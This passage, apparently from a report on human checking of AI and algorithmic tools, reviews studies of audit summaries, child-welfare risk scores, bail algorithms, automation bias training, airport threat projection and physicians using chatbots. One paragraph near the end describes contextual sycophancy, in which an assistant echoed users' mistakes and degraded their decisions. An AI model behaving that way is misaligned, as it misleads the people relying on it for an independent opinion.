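The guidance describes an imaginary firm that uses AI to summarise the minutes of a client's board meetings. The firm tests the tool on companies of different sizes and industries, makes it cite the passage behind each point, and warns staff about the mistakes found in testing. It still requires the auditor to read the minutes. The firm considered a more elaborate system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models could be consistent enough.

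Reading the original is an independent check, and the only one of these precautions that would reliably expose an omission from the summary. It also takes up much of the time the summary might have saved. And because the auditor reads the minutes to corroborate the summary, they probably already know which points the AI picked out. The British screening readers also had the whole image in front of them, yet they missed more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them.

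Firms can only pass on knowledge of a tool's failures if they collect it. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the UK audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including the early AI ones. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it. Only two recorded the tool's limitations in the approval documents, although others said they covered them in training and guidance. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored their tools mostly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing.

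The review describes the firms in mid-2024, when they used generative AI mainly for assistants such as chatbots and were already planning stricter checks for AI. Their practice may have improved since, but FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says accountability for AI tools and for the quality of audits is unchanged. An auditor who signs the accounts is therefore responsible for the AI's mistakes, whether or not the firm knows where the AI tends to make them.

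## Child-welfare screeners and bail judges who overrule risk scores

Child-welfare screeners and bail judges predict how people will behave, and they often never find out whether they were right. Judges were among Shanteau's poor performers. If wicked environments can't produce good checkers, neither group should be able to tell when a risk score is wrong. Researchers were able to test this on real decisions in one county because a technical fault made some scores wrong, and in one city because judges heard cases more or less at random.

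### What a call screener sees

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the report) or screen it out. The county must investigate allegations of abuse, so the tool matters only where the screener has a choice.

The screener takes down the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and enters the details. The tool then produces a score from 1 to 20. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that all this takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. The score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from the home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version also predicted whether anyone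 would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped that prediction because a new report may not reflect serious harm.

In the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a removal score of 18 or more marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a "high-risk protocol" label replaces the number when the score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives in the home. A "low-risk protocol" label appears when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override the default set by either label, and they regularly do. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff agreed with only 61 per cent of the automatic screen-in flags, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny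 Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### Scores calculated from missing records

Until February 2019, a fault in the system caused some database queries to wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could be scored as if it had none. Screeners didn't know about the fault and the display showed no sign of it, so the wrong scores were confident errors. Most were only slightly wrong, and more were too low than too high.

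De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each screener saw with the score that correct data would have produced. They studied 11,802 reports for which the screener saw a score and had a choice. Screeners clearly paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they still screened in about 45 per cent of reports overall, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct removal score was 18 or more.

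| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| All reports displayed as mandatory screen-ins | 66% |
| Reports wrongly displayed as mandatory screen-ins | 57% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate reports whose displayed scores were too low as other reports with similar displayed scores. These investigations were usually justified. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

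Screeners resisted wrong mandatory labels less strongly than wrongly low scores. They screened out 43 per cent of the wrongly labelled reports, compared with 34 per cent of all labelled reports. Screeners had to go to a supervisor to reject a label, but could investigate a low-scoring report without asking anyone. Radiologists showed the opposite pattern, but they had to search a whole image to find something the AI had missed, whereas a screener has already heard the allegation and looked up the family before the score appears.

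In a 2022 paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tested these results more strictly. The scoring errors were not random, because a zero distorts a score most when it replaces a long record. So they compared reports with the same correct score and controlled for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. Screeners were still more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, and the families they investigated were more likely to need services.

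The evidence on wrong mandatory labels was less reassuring. Screeners investigated reports with these labels more often than similar reports without them, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure, but the result is compatible with the earlier one if screeners only partly resisted the wrong labels.

Neither analysis shows that screeners noticed an error. Screeners who ignored the score and judged each family from its records would have produced much the same pattern. The "correct" score is also only what the model would have calculated from the right data, and it can still be wrong about a family.

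When a report deserved a mandatory label, screeners investigated it at the same high rate whether or not the label appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that using the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool improved decisions even when its score was wrong.

### Why the screeners could resist

The most likely explanation is that screeners could check the scores independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners could still hear the caller's account and open the county's records, which held the correct values. The fault had not affected those records, but the tool also drew on them. If a record had been wrong, both the screener and the score could have repeated the mistake, and only the caller's account might have exposed it.

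The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A display that listed "previous investigations: 0" might have helped a screener spot the fault, but it might also have led others to think they didn't need to open the records.

Many of the screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, with 16 who had started later and 49 temporary staff. At the same score, the senior screeners investigated more often. The less experienced staff followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they compensated for the fault any less well. With only 11 senior screeners, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gives little support to the idea that screeners compensated because of years of unaided practice. Training on the tool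 can't explain much either, since it was a three-hour session on how the model worked and how well it predicted.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed the screeners. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was causing a family's problems, and judged the score against that explanation. They didn't know which data the tool used or how much each item counted, so some reran it with slightly different details to see what changed. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

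Screeners also rejected scores that contained no technical error. One worker argued that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today" (GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). That may be right, but it's much harder to check than whether a record is missing. Judging whether an old prison term still matters requires a prediction, and Meehl's clinicians usually made less accurate predictions than formulas did.

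### A trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies don't establish whether children were safer because people could overrule the score. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who decided together which reports to investigate. The teams could consult a score for a random selection of families in a sample of 4,681.

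Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more reports overall and no more of the high-scoring children. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some work searching a family's history, and that they talked more about how the family's circumstances had changed. The tool was most useful for complicated reports and those the teams were unsure about.

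Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. This result is less secure because it comes from a simulation, as legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The trial didn't test wrong scores, but it suggests that people can add something to a score even when they get very little feedback. A family that the team screens out often never learns it was reported, and the team may hear nothing more unless someone reports the family again.

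### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

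The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. They usually used this report to decide before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They released 83 per cent of defendants, and overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases few people may have little misconduct to answer for simply because of being strict. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. If *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* released, and *A*ⱼ is the rate under the algorithm's choices, the effect of the judge's discretion is

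*M*ⱼ − *A*ⱼ.

A positive number means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

*A*ⱼ includes people the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at about the same time to judges more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar people, but some released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their misconduct rates are close to what the rate would be if the court released the whole group. The researchers plotted every judge's release and misconduct rates, drew a line through them and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for each cut-off on the risk scale to get the algorithm's results at different release rates.

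They estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

The first finding is more certain. The 90 per cent estimate fell only to 87 per cent when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and its standard error is about 6 points, compared with 14 points for the 69 per cent estimate. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with any share of judges from zero to 98 per cent doing worse than the algorithm.

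### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges were not just luck. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated with performance in the second half at 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise.

Years of experience, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor did not distinguish the better judges from the rest. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group included any judge with less than a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members may not have outperformed the algorithm.

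Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and weighed its inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated how each group weighed those inputs. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, like Goldberg's clinicians, while the better judges did better than theirs. The researchers conclude that the better judges made good use of private information, meaning facts they had that the algorithm did not use.

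The weaker judges seem to have used such facts badly. They were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although such factors predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones put more weight on race.

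The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. This resembles Hogarth's hot stove effect, except that the judge hearing the new charge was generally not the one who had released the defendant.

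Private information could plausibly explain the good overrides, but the evidence is partly indirect. The details researchers could extract from the reports explained very little of the better judges' advantage. Those judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If these measures prevented some misconduct, the judges may have been better at managing risk rather than at spotting wrong scores.

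### One-sided feedback

A bail judge can find out that someone they released committed a crime, but not that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. The judge could therefore become steadily stricter while believing that experience supports it.

In the study, misconduct was 15.9 per cent among the people the judges released, but the researchers estimate that it would have been only 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Together, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. That estimate is rough, and the true figure could be as high as 20 per cent. Even then, four in five detained defendants would have committed no misconduct, and the judges could not have learned this from those defendants' cases.

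Blame is one-sided too, and a recommendation can shift some of it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. In Kentucky, recommendations had the opposite effect. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk was the same. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows a recommendation may therefore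 be seeking protection from blame rather than agreeing with it.

### Can a wicked environment produce good checkers?

The screeners look much better than the judges, but they faced different problems. The screeners saw scores that were wrong because data were missing from the calculation, and they had access to the correct data. The judges faced a working algorithm, so they could improve on it only if they had useful information that it lacked. The screeners might have done as badly as the judges when overruling correct scores, and the judges might have noticed if a report had wrongly shown zeros for all prior arrests.

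The Allegheny result is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the claim about wicked environments. A screener can see that a low score doesn't fit a long record of neglect, even without knowing how the child's life turned out. Poor feedback about outcomes does less harm when the checker can look up something that contradicts the error.

Bail fits the claim better, since experience made no measurable difference to how well judges overrode the algorithm. Yet a few judges apparently did it well, so a wicked environment doesn't rule out skill, though it makes skill hard to recognise. A court couldn't identify its best judges by seniority or by how often they overrode the algorithm, and judges couldn't tell from their own cases whether they were overriding it well.

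Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct, so that the judges learn which private information matters. On its own, this feedback would show them more of the mistakes they already see. A court could also show the misconduct rate for each judge's released defendants beside the algorithm's rate at the same release rate, much as Snellman's weekly table compared forecasters with their computer guidance. A fair comparison would need far more cases, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to judge anyone's performance.

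## Training with planted errors and courses on AI

Ordinary work gives people little practice at catching a good AI system's mistakes. If a tool is wrong once in 500 cases and a checker reviews 20 cases a day, a mistake comes up once every 25 working days, or about ten times a year.

An employer can provide more practice by planting errors. If 2 per cent of the cases contain a planted error, the checker meets one every two and a half days, or about 100 a year. The employer knows where the errors are, so it can tell the checker at once whether they caught each one. It can also estimate the checker's catch rate. Someone who catches 60 of 100 planted errors probably has a true catch rate between 50 and 70 per cent. Ten real mistakes, some of them undiscovered, would give no useful estimate.

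Planting errors has drawbacks, however. Someone has to invent the errors and remove them before they reach a patient or client, and checkers practice only on the kinds of mistake that person thought of. Planted errors also raise the share of wrong outputs about elevenfold, which could make the checker suspicious of everything. By the earlier rule, a checker whose rejections reverse the answer improves accuracy only if they are more than 499 times as likely to reject one of this tool's errors as one of its correct outputs, so the employer also needs to count how often the checker rejects correct outputs.

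### Meeting a failure instead of hearing about one

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin tested this kind of training with a simulated spacecraft. Engineering students supervised its life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested how to fix it. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Checking took some effort, because each reading disappeared after ten seconds and the students had two other tasks.

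Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) warned all their students that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly in training. In the test, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

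| Student's error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missed alarm. After experiencing one, though, they did almost as well as the students who had met missed alarms in training, so they seem to have learned much the same lesson from a single failure on the job. Training lets people learn that lesson earlier and safely. With a tool that errs once in 500 cases, the first failure could take weeks to arrive, and it could harm somebody.

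What students learned from one kind of failure did not carry over to another. Students who had met missed alarms in training checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14, but they were no better at rejecting the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault.

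Treating the two functions separately makes some sense, because a machine can be good at detecting faults and bad at explaining them. But it also means that practice with one type of error may not protect people from another. A lawyer who has been caught out by an invented case might start looking up every citation and still accept a wrong description of a real one. Bahner and colleagues analysed only 23 students, so their experiment could have missed a small amount of transfer, but it gives no sign of a large amount.

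Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. The students first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Later, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all the students a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

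Among students in the longer session, those who had seen the aid fail early checked 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the others. The extra checking did not take significantly more time. These students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only slowly, but they could still accept its good advice because they could check the readings when in doubt.

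The longest session lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether one early failure would still make people careful months later. The aid also gave about one wrong diagnosis for every ten correct ones, far more than a good AI system would. Employers would probably have to repeat the training, but these experiments don't show how often.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

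More checking doesn't always lead to better decisions. Of the 11 students in the larger experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of the five seemed to have been at best partly aware of what they had looked at.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found the same thing in another experiment. Eighteen students followed a wrong diagnosis, though 11 had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Those who missed it apparently still went through the checks they had learned but had stopped thinking about the results.

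An organisation can easily record whether a checker opened the scan, the contract or the court decision, but not whether the checker took in what was there. Planted errors can test this, since a checker who opens the original and still approves a planted mistake hasn't examined the original properly. Asking checkers to write down what they found could also test this, though these experiments did not try it.

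Manzey and colleagues also report that the students verified simple faults almost completely but did less checking on complex ones, where they had to operate the controls and watch what happened. This was most noticeable among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it. Training that uses only easily checked errors would miss this problem.

### Warnings, prompts and a second person

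Employers often prefer cheaper remedies, such as telling people to verify everything or adding a second person to check. Skitka tested both in another experiment for NASA, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The task was like the one in the earlier NASA experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as co-pilot, helping to watch the instruments and doing multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other work.

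The students received one of three kinds of training. One group learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. A second group learned that they must check every instruction. A third group also had to check every instruction, and the experimenters explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid.

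| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told they must check, with the errors explained | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the weakest training. The on-screen prompt, the second person and the bare instruction to check made no significant difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, adds that pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error. A parallel NASA study also found the bias in two-person crews of pilots, but it included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

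The explanation probably helped with only one kind of error because a wrong instruction appears on the screen and can remind people of what they learned, while a missed event provides no such reminder. In Berlin, students became better at noticing missed alarms only after they had experienced one, which suggests that people need practice more than explanation to avoid omission errors.

These results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, at least for an hour or two among students, and that the choice of training matters a great deal. An employer would welcome a fall from 64 to 43 per cent, and the Berlin students who had met a wrong diagnosis made fewer than a quarter as many commission errors as the others. The results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, but that conclusion holds if "prevent"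 means eliminate, because every trained group still made errors.

Skitka does not report how many correct instructions each group ignored, so the extra warnings might have made students more selective about which instructions they followed, or only more doubtful of all of them. The students also started the test straight after the lesson, when they were most likely to remember it.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

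Airport security already uses planted targets in everyday work, in a system called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software displays a message that it was a test and removes the picture so that the screener can judge the real bag. The screener also gets a message after missing one. The PERFORMS test sets give radiologists similar feedback, but separately from their normal work. Airport screeners can't try harder just for the test, because they don't know which bag contains it.

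Screeners need this practice partly because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who nearly always answer "no" get used to giving that answer.

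The same effect could make a better AI system harder to supervise. If its developers halve the number of errors, checkers may miss a larger share of the remaining ones, even if those are no subtler.

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that rarity mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target, rather than their ability to tell targets from other objects. When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

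This is encouraging for planted errors, but part of the benefit may come from readiness to raise the alarm rather than from sharper judgement. That readiness is worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm leads only to a bag search and a few minutes' delay, but it would do more harm than good for the free doubter in the earlier arithmetic.

It is much harder to show that threat image projection helps screeners find real bombs. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't compare detection rates before and after it introduces the system, and a missed bomb may go unnoticed. Researchers can instead count how many projected images screeners detect, or inspectors can carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint. But a screener who gets better at spotting the projected images may partly have learned to recognise the pictures in the software's library.

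Screeners also search the bag themselves rather than check a machine's assessment of it. A closer equivalent for AI would be to show radiologists a mammogram with a known cancer and the AI's mark removed. That would give them practice at finding cancers the AI had not flagged, the task on which the British screening readers did so badly.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

Most organisations teach their staff about AI in a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such training. Their 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model,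 as well as their usual reference sources.

Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
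|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in the other three must have fallen from about 90 to about 62 per cent. Some physicians also avoided the errors because they didn't consult ChatGPT; about 70 per cent of participants in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

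The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only eight, perhaps because they used ChatGPT less, the course did harm. Sánchez likewise concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

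The trial also had no group working without AI. Physicians who received three wrong recommendations did not get the three good ones that the others received, so part of the gap may reflect lost help rather than harmful advice.

A Spanish simulation illustrates why such a baseline matters. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors talk to simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations. When the AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors can make the same error without seeing the suggestion because a case that misleads the AI can also mislead a person. Overall, the assistant raised the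 share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. One of the study's three listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

A course that taught only suspicion could also make things worse. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested one possible explanation, which they did not test, that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. More warnings about AI errors would not help physicians who do this.

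### Trials with a comparison group

Few of the new trials compare trained people with untrained ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* examines whether 60 physicians reason better with access to a language model, but all of them had received AI training.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) compared people who had taken part in an AI-literacy intervention with people who had not. Participants ranked items in a survival exercise, received advice from an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. How well they ranked the items at first predicted how well they did at the end, but the intervention had no significant effect. The exercise was not professional work, and a different lesson might have worked better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a brief lesson on AI makes people better at using its advice.

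In another trial, trained physicians did better when they had more information about the AI's recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, and the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

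The physicians received the case-by-case rating together with the overall accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. The rating probably produced most of the effect, as similar information did for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots.

The traffic light also changes the problem, because an error with a red light beside it is no longer a confident error. The hard cases are those where the other models make the same mistake and the light is green. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than those language models make naturally. The physicians might also come to trust the green light as uncritically as others trust the original answer.

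### Deciding before the AI answers

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts remedies for over-reliance into two main groups. Some give people a better idea of how reliable the system is, while others get them to consider the evidence for themselves. The best-known method of the second kind is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

Having checkers give their own answer before they see the AI's ensures that they examine the case, keeps their skills in use and leaves a record of what they thought. In the Milan mammogram study, however, it barely reduced how often radiologists followed wrong recommendations. Checkers can compare their initial answer with the AI's, but they still have to decide which is right.

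In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, and then ranked them again after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Those who started with the weakest answers gained the most.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The exercise had no group that skipped the lecture or took a second look without AI, so there is no way to tell how much the lecture or the AI contributed. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a discussion led by teachers, which would let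 the 26 students who got worse know that their first answers were better.

Chatbots create a further problem because users often tell them what they already think. In the survival exercise, the assistant's advice tended to repeat mistakes from the person's first ranking. The more of those mistakes it repeated, the worse its advice and the person's final ranking were. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* attributes this to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to go along with its user.

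So a first judgement protects people only if they keep it from the AI. If a doctor includes a diagnosis in the question, the AI may repeat it instead of giving a second opinion, and the doctor will then feel more certain without any new evidence. Software could keep the first answer separate by recording it where the model can't read it.

### Practising against a panel of experts

Planted errors work only where somebody knows the right answer. When child-welfare screeners and bail judges make a decision, often nobody learns what would have happened if they had decided differently. Gary Klein's ShadowBox method trains people for such work by using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcome.

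A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as what to do next, what to worry about most or what information to look for, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts do this once, in advance, so they don't need to attend the training. Much of the learning comes from the experts' reasons, which can reveal a cue the trainee overlooked. The interviews with neonatal nurses served a similar purpose.

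In an evaluation Klein and Joseph Borders published in 2016, American military personnel who took the training gave rankings that matched the experts' more closely than a comparison group's did. This shows that people can learn to see a situation more as the experts do, but not that they make better decisions in the field or catch more machine errors.

The method's value depends on the panel's judgment. Experienced fire commanders know a lot about fires, so learning to agree with them is useful. A panel of senior bail judges would be riskier, since seniority made no measurable difference to how well judges overruled their algorithm. Trainees who learned to match such a panel might pick up its habit of detaining people for having no telephone number, and would become more confident because they agreed with it.

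An employer could combine the two approaches to train people to check AI. It could put a known error into an AI-written report and ask several experts to review the report without telling them where the error was. Trainees would then compare their notes only with those of the experts who found the error, to see what had made those experts suspicious.
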